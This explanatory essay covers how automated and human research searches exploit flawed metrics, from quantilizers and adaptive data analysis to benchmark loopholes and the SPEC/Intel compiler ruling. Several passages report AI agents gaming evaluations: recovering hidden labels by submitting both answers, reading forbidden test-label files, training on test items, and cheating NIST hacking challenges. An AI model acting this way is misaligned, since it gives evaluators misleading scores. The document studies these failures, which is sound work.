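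One proposed change was a variant of Muon, a procedure for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Most similar changes had helped in other settings, so a simple statistical method that looks up similar past experiments predicted a gain of 0.018. But in this setting the starting program already used Muon. Claude, without any records of past experiments, predicted a loss of 0.035, and the actual loss was 0.036. A human engineer with a good plausibility prior might have made the same prediction. Not every model has such a prior. Across 13 models tested on one setting without records, the correlations between predicted and actual results ranged from 0.62 down to −0.36, so the worst model tended to rank good changes below bad ones.

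*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested whether models can both choose experiments and forecast their results. On eight AI research tasks, either the model or a human expert decided what to try, and a separate coding agent did the programming. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempts with less than half the computing time, an estimated 2.3-fold advantage with a wide 95% interval (1.15 to 4.37). In a related test, models predicted the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess, which repeats the last score, and the best accuracy that random variation allows.

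Both tests, though, covered only forecasts of the metric, not whether a gain would be genuine, and the human prior concerns the goal. A perfect forecaster of scores would predict 100% for the lookup list and put it at the top of the queue. A model could become very good at forecasting scores and still lack the part of a researcher's judgement that matters most for degenerate solutions.

Jaffe and Sherburn also noticed that the strongest human participants first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. These participants were applying their prior again when they judged a result, which the model mostly did not do.

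### Agents that converge on the same idea

In two Anthropic studies, groups of agents concentrated on a few kinds of idea. If they had had no expectations about which ideas would work, they would have spread out over many.

In the first, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the open problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. To track variety, they sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families and calculated the Shannon entropy, H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of agents working in each family. The entropy is about 3.2 bits when the nine agents work in nine different families and zero when they all work in the same one. Agents that chose their own directions soon gathered in a few families, such as self-training, where a model learns from its own predictions. Another team, whose agents each began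 with a different, loosely worded direction, stayed varied, improved faster and ended with a higher score.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) examined 1,601 training methods that Claude agents had proposed to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give way to a user's mistaken belief, and 98% of the methods for it used self-distillation, which here meant training the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature. Each team of agents began by surveying earlier work, and the sycophancy methods built on a well-known 2023 paper.

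Starting agents from different ideas did not keep their methods varied. Chen and colleagues gave five agents five different ideas from human researchers for jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. Variety started at 1.9 bits out of a possible 3, compared with 1.5 when all five agents shared one idea, but the difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the runs, variety was near 0.4 bits. In the earlier study, by contrast, separate directions kept the agents' methods different. The instructions in Chen and colleagues' study may explain the discrepancy, since they let an agent drop the human idea once another was clearly doing better.

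The 98% figure probably exaggerates how narrow the agents' own expectations are. The rules barred them from copying a stronger model's answers, which pushed them towards the trained model's own output. Each method also had only about 30 minutes of training on one processor, too little for most reinforcement learning. And the agents shared a leaderboard, so some of the agreement came from copying what had scored well rather than from expectations they held before seeing any scores. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) suggests that narrowing driven by scores, in agents that edit code, is a form of Goodhart's law. Agents keep making the edits that reliably move the metric, even when the underlying system has not improved.

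Agents can also propose unusual methods when they are required to. Chen and colleagues ran a version in which an agent could train a model only if a second model rated the proposal surprising enough. The novelty rating of the winning sycophancy method rose from 39 to 64 out of 100, compared with an average of 36 for the human researchers' ideas. In a broader audit of the trained models' behaviour, the more novel method did much better than the ordinary one on power-seeking and worse on sycophancy.

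Agents therefore have some kind of prior, drawn largely from what people have written, but it need not match the judgement of a research community. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave six models, most of them fairly small, the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. They collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with human papers published in 2026. The proposals matched the human papers only 18% as often as the human papers matched one another. They shared the field's problems and motivations far more often than its approaches.

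Reviewers who did not know which documents came from a model rated the expected success of the unmatched proposals at 47 out of 100, against 72 for human papers that no proposal had matched. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions. Many probably were, but some may have been good ideas that people had overlooked, because the reviewers were using their own priors, and the experts in the 2025 test could not tell which of two published ideas had worked.

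### A useful idea that people had not considered

Some of the agents' odd ideas worked. Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied how to train a strong model on a weaker model's labels. They scored each method by how much of the performance gap it closed between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning known methods and closed 0.23 of the gap. Nine agents closed 0.97 of it within five days, and agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail.

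Wen, Qiu and colleagues call a few of the ideas "alien" and give the example of Overlap Density, a method that scored 0.75. It uses the strong model's internal representation of each training example to find similar examples. It checks whether the weak model gave them the same label, whether the label is predictable from the representation, how crowded that region is and whether the weak model was moderately unsure. It combines the four measures and trains on the best-scoring half of the examples. Each step is ordinary statistics, and the researchers could follow the agents' solutions. Understanding them took far less time than inventing them would have.

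People and agents both appear to make this kind of discovery by recombining known parts. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model search the literature and classify 540 of the solutions that models had submitted in their tests. None contained a component new to the literature, and neither did the human experts' solutions. Of the experts' solutions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% modified a known part.

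An unfamiliar idea also needs more checking, because nobody can reliably predict where it will fail. When Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on new kinds of data, one worked on both mathematics and programming problems, and the other failed on programming.

### How agents differ from blind variation

An agent's proposals are informed, as AlphaEvolve's were, and an agent can also interpret a failure. Wen, Qiu and colleagues give the example of a sound method that scores badly because its training becomes unstable. Evolutionary search receives only the bad score and might abandon the direction. An agent can read the training log, correct the setting that caused the instability and run the method again.

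This knowledge makes accidental exploits such as the empty list less likely, but it also helps an agent work out more elaborate ones. In the April study, some agents recovered hidden test labels by submitting both possible answers and seeing which scored higher. A plausibility prior doesn't rule out this trick, because it clearly works on the metric. A human researcher could also think of it, but would then have to decide whether it was fair.

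## Why a narrow search protects a flawed metric

A flaw in a metric does no damage until a searcher proposes a solution that exploits the flaw. How soon that happens depends on how many solutions the searcher tries and on its base distribution, the probability of proposing each possible solution before seeing any scores. A human researcher's base distribution gives ordinary classifiers nearly all the probability and the lookup list almost none.

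### Sampling from the top of a trusted distribution

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) turned this into a method called the quantilizer, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). A maximiser picks the solution with the highest score, whereas a quantilizer draws at random from the top fraction q of a base distribution of solutions, ranked by score. If q = 0.1 and the base distribution is taken from human researchers, the quantilizer picks a solution that a person might have proposed and that scores in the top tenth of such proposals.

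Taylor proved a limit on how badly this can go. Let D(a) be the base probability of solution a, and let c(a) be its hidden cost, meaning any harm or failure that the metric leaves out. The kept solutions have a total base probability of q, so the quantilizer divides by q to make their probabilities add up to 1. It chooses a kept solution with probability D(a)/q and any other with probability 0. (A solution on the cut-off gets something in between.) So its probability Q(a) is never more than D(a)/q, and therefore

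expected cost = Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) c(a) / q = (1/q) × the base distribution's expected cost.

Suppose 1 in 100,000 of a researcher's proposals is degenerate, and the degenerate ones outscore all the others. A quantilizer that draws at random from the top 1% picks a degenerate proposal 1 time in 1,000, whereas a maximiser picks one every time, however rare they are.

No other method that scores as well can guarantee a lower cost. If a method makes some solution more than 1/q times as likely as the base distribution does, that solution might account for all the hidden cost.

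The proof assumes that hidden costs are never negative, so the metric may overrate a solution but never underrate it. Suppose half of all proposals carry a hidden benefit of 100, the other half carry a hidden harm of 100, and the metric ranks the harmful half first. The base distribution's expected cost is zero, but a quantilizer that draws from the top half always does harm. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that when hidden benefits and hidden harms are both unlimited, only plain imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

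The base distribution must also be safe on average, because the bound on a quantilizer's expected harm is a multiple of the base distribution's. If people propose a degenerate solution once in 50 tries, the top 1% may consist entirely of degenerate solutions. The bound also covers only a single choice, and MIRI notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games. If a plan has ten steps and the quantilizer draws each from the top tenth, a particular sequence of steps can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as under the base distribution.

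Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed metrics. In one, a video pinball game, the player could score without limit by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring fraction of recorded human games. In all three tasks, they did better on the true goal than ordinary reinforcement learning, which gamed the metric each time. But they clearly beat imitation of all the human games in only one task, a hopping robot, and only when they copied the top 1%. In the other two, imitating all the games did slightly better. The pinball data contained 380 games, so the top 1% was about four games, which may have been too few to learn from.

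### More tries, or a different searcher

Researchers usually try several ideas and keep the best rather than quantilize, but a similar bound holds. In n independent draws from the base distribution D, the chance that solution a appears is at most n × D(a), so the expected cost of the winner is at most n times that of a single draw. A researcher who submits the best of 50 ideas therefore has the same bound as a quantilizer with q = 1/50.

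If a share p of proposals are degenerate, the chance that n proposals include at least one degenerate one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of proposals that are degenerate | Chance of meeting one in 50 tries | Chance in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.05% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 99.995% |

The top left cell represents a careful human team. If a program makes 10,000 proposals exactly like the team's, the risk that the exploit appears rises to nearly one in ten. If a searcher with less feel for the task makes only 50 proposals, the risk is about one in twenty. Automated search can combine more proposals with less feel for the task, and then the exploit is almost certain to appear.

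So a metric that has worked for years, like the geologists' criterion for rock layers, may have been in the top left cell the whole time.

The table assumes that the tries are independent and that the searcher keeps whatever scores best. A person who comes across an exploit may recognise it and reject it, which lowers the risk further. Evolutionary search raises the risk, because later proposals are copies of earlier winners.

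The value of p also depends on the exploit. Because a language model draws on knowledge, its p is presumably lower than that of random changes for accidents like the empty list, but could be higher for more elaborate tricks.

### The luckiest of 200 submissions

A wide search can also inflate a score when no solution is degenerate. Suppose 200 submissions each classify 80% of new items correctly, and the organisers score them all on the same 1,000 items. Chance gives each score a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or 1.26 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of 200 scores lies on average about 2.75 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 83.5%, which is 3.5 points above its true accuracy.

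This kind of inflation grows slowly with the number of submissions. With 10,000 submissions instead of 200, the winner's false advantage rises only to 4.9 points. With 200 submissions and 10,000 test items, it falls to 1.1 points. An agent that submits one unchanged method 200 times can gain in the same way if the method's results vary that much between runs.

Similar submissions gain less from luck. Suppose all 200 classifiers get the same 75% of items right and the same 15% wrong, and each is right half the time on the remaining 10%. Their accuracy is still 80%, but they differ on only about 100 items, and the winner's advantage shrinks to about 1.4 points. A research community whose members build similar things is therefore partly protected from top scores inflated by luck.

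### When each try depends on earlier scores

In the last example, nobody used one score to choose the next submission, but real researchers nearly always do. The survey *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2017) explains that the classical guarantees for a held-out test assume the analyst chose the analysis independently of the data. Once the analyst has used the held-out data, any new idea tested on it depends partly on earlier results from the same data.

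For the contestant with the 700 random lists, the best single list would score about 52.5% on the 4,000 odd-or-even questions by luck, but combining the lists according to their scores gave 59%. With 7,000 lists, the best single one would reach about 53% and the combination about 77%. More tries therefore help mainly when the contestant uses earlier scores to build a new submission.

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues drew attention to this problem in machine learning in 2015 and started a field called adaptive data analysis. It studies how far the least accurate of t scores, measured on n test items, can be from its true value. The table shows how this error grows with t in the main results, for n = 10,000. It omits constant factors, so only comparisons between cells are meaningful.

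| Number of scores (t) | Submissions fixed in advance: √(log t / n) | Submissions that depend on exact earlier scores: √(t / n) | The same, when organisers add noise to the scores: t^¼ / √n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 points | 10 points | 3 points |
| 10,000 | 3 points | 100 points | 10 points |

The middle column is no better than splitting the test set into t pieces and using a new one for each score. The last column relies on noise that hides the influence of any single test item, an idea from privacy research. Its guarantee still becomes worthless once t approaches n², and there is evidence that no practical method can do much better.

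Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt proposed a different remedy in 2015, called the ladder. The organisers publish a new score only when a submission beats the best so far by a meaningful margin. The contestant with the random lists would learn almost nothing, because hardly any list would beat the best score by that much.

### Models of ordinary researchers

These are worst cases, and the middle column implies that a popular test set would have become useless long ago. Arora and Zhang (*Rip van Winkle's Razor*, 2021) note that tens of thousands of papers have used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose test images have not changed since 2012. The usual reply was that real researchers are not trying to defeat the test set. Two groups tried to formalize that reply mathematically.

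*Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Zrnic and Hardt, 2019) describes an analyst who updates their memory after each score and chooses what to try next from that memory alone. If the analyst has a recency bias, each new score multiplies the influence of all earlier scores by a factor λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.9, about a third of a score's influence is left ten steps later. Such an analyst behaves almost exactly like one who sees only the last few scores, and so can't build up much information about the test set.

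For this analyst, the error grows as √(K log t / n), where K = log(1/(1−λ)) / log(1/λ). K is 1 when λ is 0.5, about 22 when λ is 0.9 and about 460 when λ is 0.99. With 10,000 scores on 10,000 items, and ignoring constants again, these values give errors of 3, 14 and 65 points. So a forgetful analyst is nearly as safe as one who fixed every submission in advance, while an analyst who forgets nothing faces the worst-case error. Zrnic and Hardt get a similar result for analysts with an anchoring bias, who give new scores less and less weight over time.

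The contestant with the random lists has to give every score equal weight, from the first to the last, which is easier for a computer than for a person. An agent that rereads a complete log of its experiments is less likely to forget early results than a researcher is, so forgetting may protect the metric less when agents do the search. Arora and Zhang object that the hypothesis about researchers' memories seems impossible to test and provides no guidance on how to spot overfitting.

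Arora and Zhang's own explanation depends on how briefly the finished model can be described. If a model can be described in k bits, it is one of at most 2ᵏ possible models. On a test set of n examples, even the luckiest of these overstates its accuracy by at most about √(k/n), however the researcher arrived at it. Describing a modern network by its parameters would make k far too large, so they define k as the length of the shortest message that would let an imagined expert referee reproduce the result. Like Rip van Winkle waking from his long sleep, this referee knows everything in the field up to the day the test set was created, but nothing since.

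The referee understands "train with momentum 0.9" because momentum is older than the test set. "Use batch normalization" needs a full explanation, since that technique came later and people may have adopted it because it did well on this test set.

Arora and Zhang wrote such messages for two image classifiers, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-264. For ResNet-152 they needed 426 bits if the referee already knew AlexNet, an influential network whose design was probably independent of the 2012 test images, and 729 bits otherwise. ResNet-152 had an error rate of 4.49% on the 50,000 test images. The shorter message limits its true error rate to at most 7.39% with 95% confidence, and the longer one to at most 8.49%. A less economical way of counting bits raised these limits to 7.89% and 9.49%. The limits are loose, but the worst-case theory gives no useful limit.

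A model that looks up its answers in a list has no short description. The list for 10,000 digit images takes about 33,000 bits, and a referee who has never seen the test set can't fill in any of the answers. The estimate therefore offers no guarantee for such a model.

A short description guards only against fitting the chance details of a particular test set. Other exploits can have short descriptions, such as "Overwrite the scoring file" or an instruction to train on X-rays from two hospitals, which could reproduce the pneumonia classifiers that relied on the hospital cue. When the scorer or the data rewards the wrong thing, the protection has to come from a low chance that anyone proposes a solution that exploits this.

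### New test sets for old benchmarks

In 2019 two groups measured how much overfitting years of test set reuse had caused. One group, Benjamin Recht and colleagues, made new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark, following the original procedures as closely as possible. They tested well-known models from the previous seven years on the new sets. According to Arora and Zhang, error rates were as much as 10 to 15 percentage points higher than on the old sets.

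Recht and colleagues found signs that this drop had a cause other than severe overfitting. Models designed before ImageNet existed, which nobody could have tuned to its test images, got worse by a similar amount. The new images were probably somewhat harder, despite the care taken in choosing them. Models that had done better on the old test sets mostly did better on the new ones too, so the years of reported progress were largely real.

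The Kaggle study by Roelofs and colleagues, which typically found a gap of less than one point, avoids this problem because its public and private test items mostly came from the same source. Differences in how hard the items were could therefore explain little of the gap. Arora and Zhang point out that such a check is impossible for rare or one-off events, such as past stock prices, because nobody can collect a second sample.

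There are several possible explanations for why the overfitting was so mild. Horia Mania and colleagues pointed to the similarity of the models people submit, which limits how much the best score can owe to luck, as with the 200 classifiers above. Vitaly Feldman and colleagues showed that having many classes can reduce overfitting. A random guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes is right once in 1,000 times, so scoring a list of random guesses reveals much less about each label than it would on yes-or-no questions. Forgetful analysts and short descriptions are two other possible explanations. All four could be true at once, and we can't tell from the 2019 results how much each contributed, because nobody can rerun a research community's work with one of them removed.

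### Tests with agents as the searchers

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) used an agent's ability to start again to test the idea of short descriptions. They had Claude agents develop models on eight datasets, ranging from census records to image generation. An agent could run up to several hundred experiments, and after each it saw a score on the same reused data. The researchers also kept separate data that the agent never saw. Scores on the reused and unseen data stayed close on all eight datasets.

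Bertran and colleagues then had a second agent summarise each record-setting method in a few dozen tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent received only this summary and the training data. With a 32-token summary, it came within 5% of the original result or beat it in 38 of 41 cases. For one language-model recipe with about 30 special settings, a 16-token summary still worked, but an 8-token summary did not.

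They also limited what the agent learned from the reused data by using a version of the ladder that reported only whether a model had set a new record. On all eight datasets, agents given these yes-or-no answers did as well as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. Yes-or-no answers also make it possible to count the sequences of answers an agent could have seen. For an agent that sets its seventh record within 50 submissions, there are at most about 14 million. With 5,000 test items, that is few enough to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the seventh record score is within 4.7 points of the model's true score.

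Conditions in these runs were favourable, since the agents could not open the reused data to write a lookup list and the prompt told them to "try a range of approaches". In a harsher version, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the data and told them to maximise the score by any means. For several tasks they also used smaller test sets or added wrong labels, so that memorising would help. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the score was more than 10% better than on the unseen data, often because the agents had trained on the test items. Fresh agents given a 128-token summary could not reproduce any of these 38 results, and failed on 6 of the 64 others. Failure to reproduce a result from a short summary was therefore a good sign of overfitting here.

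Other automated searches show mild inflation too. Bertran and colleagues cite a 2025 reanalysis by Lennart Schneider and colleagues of programs that tune a model's settings. Schneider's team found that overfitting to the reused data was common and usually small, but occasionally bad enough that the chosen settings were worse than the defaults.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured the inflation step by step. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model suggested up to eight changes to a classifier, and the program kept the best one if it raised the score on a fixed test set. The model could suggest only ordinary changes, such as another type of model or other input features, so there was no exploit to find. With 2,000 test items, about 19% of the accepted changes were false gains, meaning they did not help on 50,000 unseen items. In the worst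 of the search methods compared, 20.7% were false gains. The final classifier was still 7.04 points better than the first, and the test set overstated that gain by only 0.43 points. With 10,000 test items, it overstated the gain by 0.15 points.

Most of these false gains probably came from picking the luckiest candidate, and few from adapting to the test set. Sun and colleagues also tried a strict statistical test that corrects for the number of comparisons but ignores the dependence on earlier scores. With 10,000 items, about 195 changes passed this test over 30 runs, and none was false. With 2,000 items, the test rejected so many changes that the final gain fell to 2.35 points.

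With their own method, the model sees only which change, if any, the program accepted, and the method corrects for every sequence of decisions that could have occurred. By round 100, with three changes accepted, there are about 80 million such sequences. The method made no false acceptances and gained 7.02 points with 2,000 items. It accepted only about three changes per run, so most changes that ordinary selection accepted were unnecessary.

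The problem is worse when agents can see what the test contains. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that leading language models in a search loop write code fitted to the particular configurations in a benchmark, even without being asked to cheat. This can happen when the task description tells the model what the benchmark will test. In one of the *BAITBENCH* tasks, the labels are coin flips, so no honest method can beat 50% except by luck. Agents could open the file with the test labels, and many used it to choose between models despite a rule against this. Two language-model judges classed 16.3% of the final submissions on this task as reward hacking overall, though their individual rates differed considerably, at 11.7% and 21.0%.

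Together, these results suggest that revealing a few hundred scores makes a test set of several thousand items only slightly less reliable, whether a person or an agent receives them. This finding does not extend to an agent that can read the labels, because it does not need to infer them from scores.

### Errors without a ceiling

A natural way to keep an automated search near human practice is to penalise it for straying from the base distribution, while still letting it maximise the score. This is a weaker safeguard than a quantilizer. The blog post *when to use quantilization* explains that such a search tends to settle on one fixed solution, with no limit on its hidden harm. A quantilizer avoids this problem because it can't make any solution more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution.

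The usual penalty is the relative entropy, the average of log(new probability / base probability) over the solutions that the new search proposes. The penalty is zero when the search matches the base distribution exactly. Because the penalty is an average, a search can make a few solutions enormously more likely while barely increasing it.

Suppose the metric is the goal plus an unrelated error, and the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge errors are rare but not rare enough to ignore. Let the chance of an error above x be 1/x² for x above 1, so the average error is 2. A search copies the base distribution 99.9% of the time. The other 0.1% of the time, it proposes solutions whose error exceeds a million, which the base distribution produces once in 10¹² proposals. The relative entropy between the search and the base distribution is only about 0.02, yet the average score rises by about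 2,000, and none of the rise is progress towards the goal. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, equally rare solutions would have errors of about 7, and the same search would raise the average by only 0.007. Thomas Kwa and colleagues showed in 2024 that a search can exploit heavy-tailed errors in this way while staying close to its base distribution.

The quantilizer's bound on cost still holds here if the base distribution's expected cost is finite. But the top-ranked solutions are there mostly because of errors in their scores, so drawing from them brings little progress.

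How much this matters depends on the metric. Accuracy can't go above 100%, so a flawed test can overstate the accuracy of a classifier that is right 80% of the time by at most 20 points. Speedup has no upper limit, so a kernel that does no work can look hundreds of times faster than one that does the computation, and one such kernel among thousands of proposals is enough to determine which ranks first.

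## The spirit of a benchmark and how people learn it

A narrow search protects a metric until somebody thinks of an exploit. After that, the metric is protected only if that person decides not to use the exploit. A researcher may decline, even if the written rules allow it, because the exploit would violate the spirit of the benchmark, meaning what its designers and users take a good score to show.

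### Rules, expectations and validity

A team can break a written rule, break an unwritten expectation, or get a misleading score without breaking either. For example, the rules of a digit-reading competition might set a deadline and forbid changes to the scorer, but not mention training data.

| What the team does | Breaks a written rule | Breaks an unwritten expectation | Gets a misleading score |
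|---|---|---|---|
| Edits the scorer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trains on the test images | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trains a classifier that relies on a clue in the data that nobody has noticed | No | No | Yes |
| Submits an ordinary classifier an hour late | Yes | No | No |

Respect for the spirit of the benchmark can stop a team from editing the scorer or training on the test images, but not from relying on a clue that nobody has noticed.

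People who run evaluations care mostly about the last column. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, gives the definition used at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An AI model cheats when it exploits a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluators built it, and solves the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". Hamin and Edelman divide cases into solution contamination, where the model gets hold of the answer, and grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

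They searched the center's old evaluation logs for both. On one set of hacking challenges, some models looked up walkthroughs online, and at least 0.3% of the logs contained a success that came from cheating. On another, models were supposed to break into a server through a particular known weakness, but in at least 4.8% of the logs they crashed it with a flood of requests instead. This counted as a success, though it takes much less skill than the task was meant to test.

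By this definition, a model can cheat without breaking any rule in its prompt. NIST is concerned with whether a result will hold outside the evaluation. It is also concerned with fairness, because a ranking that rewards loopholes penalises models that follow the intent of the instructions.

NIST's definition suits an evaluator deciding whether to trust a score. It is less useful for explaining why people hold back, because an unwritten expectation restrains only those who recognise it.

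### Why the written rules run out

If organisers wrote every expectation into the rules, they would have what economists call a complete contingent contract, an enforceable agreement that fixes what someone will receive for every action in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why people can hardly ever write one. Even "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday and I'll pay you $200" leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

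Several of the reasons contracts are incomplete also apply to benchmarks. People drafting a contract can't think of everything, just as nobody testing GenProg's sorting program thought of the empty list. Drafting takes effort, so people skip unlikely cases. Some terms are also impossible to enforce. An organiser can forbid contestants to look through the test images at home, but can't check whether they do.

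People manage anyway, because other people's expectations fill the gaps. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from earlier work on AI safety, in which a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase is in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't mention vases. A human worker on the same terms walks around the vase, although her contract doesn't mention vases either. She knows she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or hurt her reputation, and she would probably feel ashamed. Lawyers call such unwritten obligations implied terms. Some come from courts and others from custom, and a worker can usually predict them.

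Implied terms also protect the worker, who doesn't have to finish the job if her employer locks her out. They change with the circumstances too. If the boxes contain medical equipment for people who will die without it, nobody minds if the vase breaks, unless perhaps it is sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore think that writing a community's norms into a machine would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They would rather build machines that can work out what the norms require in each case. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the argument to language models, where a complete contract would need the right reward for every possible pair of input and output.

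A benchmark's rules are an incomplete contract too. Entrants get rank or prestige in return for a score, and they work out what the rules leave out from what organisers, referees and colleagues would accept. A newcomer learns much of this the way Polanyi's apprentices learned to do research, by watching what others do and object to.

Raising the reward for the score can make the gaps matter more. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite a result by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom about jobs in which only some of the work can be measured. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers will spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. The school may do better to pay a fixed salary. By the same reasoning, a large prize for accuracy gives entrants less reason to care about anything else the benchmark's users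 want.

### Experiments on loopholes

A person who uses a loophole understands the spirit of a request and chooses to ignore it. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), this requires knowing your own goal, inferring the other person's, seeing that the two conflict and noticing that the instruction is ambiguous. The paper reports that language models can do this too. GenProg's empty list was not a loophole in this sense, because the program could not infer what anyone wanted.

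Children learn to use loopholes early. *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning* (Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman, 2021) surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. One child, told to do some reading, read a sentence. Another, told to stop jumping on "that couch", moved to a different couch. The parents reported that 45% of the children currently used loopholes and another 15% had done so in the past. The behaviour typically began at five or six, peaked at seven or eight and tapered off around nine or ten.

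Bridgers and colleagues then asked 55 adults to judge short stories in which a child obeyed a parent, refused or found a loophole. On a scale from 0 (no trouble) to 3 (a lot of trouble), they expected a loophole to get the child into 0.65 points less trouble than refusing. They also expected the parent to find the loophole funnier.

*Learning Loopholes*, a later set of studies with 733 participants, found that children were more likely to expect loopholes from other children whose goals conflicted with an adult's. According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be 'Little Lawyers'*, four-year-olds thought a loophole would bring as much trouble as ignoring the parent, whereas children from five to eight expected less trouble. By age eight, children could reliably invent loopholes on demand.

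*Loopholes*, a follow-up study in the journal Cognition, reports that using loopholes is still widespread among adults, who do it mostly with equals and superiors. People expect it most when goals conflict and open refusal has bad consequences. The study opens with an example from the Russian revolution of 1917, when officers ordered Cossack cavalry to block a march of mill-workers. The Cossacks lined up their horses as ordered, then sat still while the marchers ducked underneath the animals.

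People do not always judge loopholes mildly. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 360 adults stories about other adults. In a neutral story, a housemate tells Omar not to bounce his ball in the kitchen, so he bounces it in the living room. In a moral one, Finn steals a package from a neighbour's porch, and when a friend tells him to put it back, he does, then takes a different one. Participants rated how much trouble they expected on a scale from 0 to 10. In the neutral stories, they expected loopholes to cause 1.1 points less trouble than refusal. In the moral stories, the difference was only about 0.25 points, which could be chance. When another 150 people compared the two directly, they did not rate moral loopholes as worse than refusal. A later version of the paper added an experiment on blame, offence and permissibility, and moral context again made a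 difference.

Parece and colleagues also describe a 2022 study by Hannikainen and others, in which people judged whether someone had broken a law and whether that person deserved blame. When someone followed the law's wording but defeated its purpose, people tended to say that the person had not broken the law but deserved blame. They tended to give the opposite answers when someone broke the wording but respected the purpose. So most people already separate the first two columns of the table above, and they base blame on whether someone met the unwritten expectation.

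None of these experiments measured how often people notice a loophole and decline to use it. The survey of parents provides a hint, because children apparently use fewer loopholes just after they become good at inventing them. But the ages for this decline come from only 62 children who had stopped using loopholes, and parents may miss some of the loopholes a twelve-year-old uses.

Competitive research meets both of the conditions under which people expect loopholes. The entrant wants a high score while the organisers want an accurate measurement, and openly breaking the rules leads to disqualification. A researcher who is using the benchmark to find out which classifier works has no such conflict, and a loophole would only mislead them. The experiments also suggest that the penalty for an exploit depends on the field's attitude. The penalty is small if colleagues see the exploit as a clever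 trick, but it may be as severe as for breaking a rule if they see it as deceiving the people who rely on the score.

### SPEC and the Intel compiler

Processor makers have spent years trying to turn an unwritten expectation into a rule. The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit consortium, publishes sets of real programs that manufacturers run to show how fast their machines are. For each program in a speed test, SPEC divides a reference machine's time by the tested machine's time to get a ratio, r. The score is the geometric mean of these ratios, which for ten programs is (r₁ × r₂ × … × r₁₀)^(1/10).

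The speed depends partly on the compiler, the software that translates a program's source code into instructions for the processor. Compiler developers can study the benchmark programs and look for ways to make them run faster. Most of these improvements help other programs too, but a developer can also write one that helps only the benchmark. If that improvement doubles the speed of one program out of ten, the overall score rises by about 7%.

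The rules for the 2017 edition banned the crudest version of this by forbidding testers to use the names of the benchmark's files or variables in compiler settings. Where the detailed rules were ambiguous or didn't cover a case, testers were to go back to SPEC's stated principles. SPEC wrote that a published result is a claim that the methods behind it also speed up programs outside the benchmark, and conceded that "it is sometimes hard to draw an exact line". SPEC had no independent auditors. It assumed that testers were honest, required them to describe their methods so that others could reproduce the result, and encouraged review by their peers.

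In 2024 SPEC ruled against an optimisation in Intel's compiler that targeted a program for converting XML documents into other formats, such as web pages. In a note quoted in ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, SPEC objected that the compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" for a change of "narrow applicability". SPEC stopped publishing results that used the optimisation.

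ServeTheHome, a trade site, first counted more than 2,000 affected results, then more than 2,500 a day later. Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* gives more than 2,600. "Invalidates" is a little strong, because SPEC left the results in its database and attached the note to each one. Most of the results were for Sapphire Rapids, one generation of Intel's server processors.

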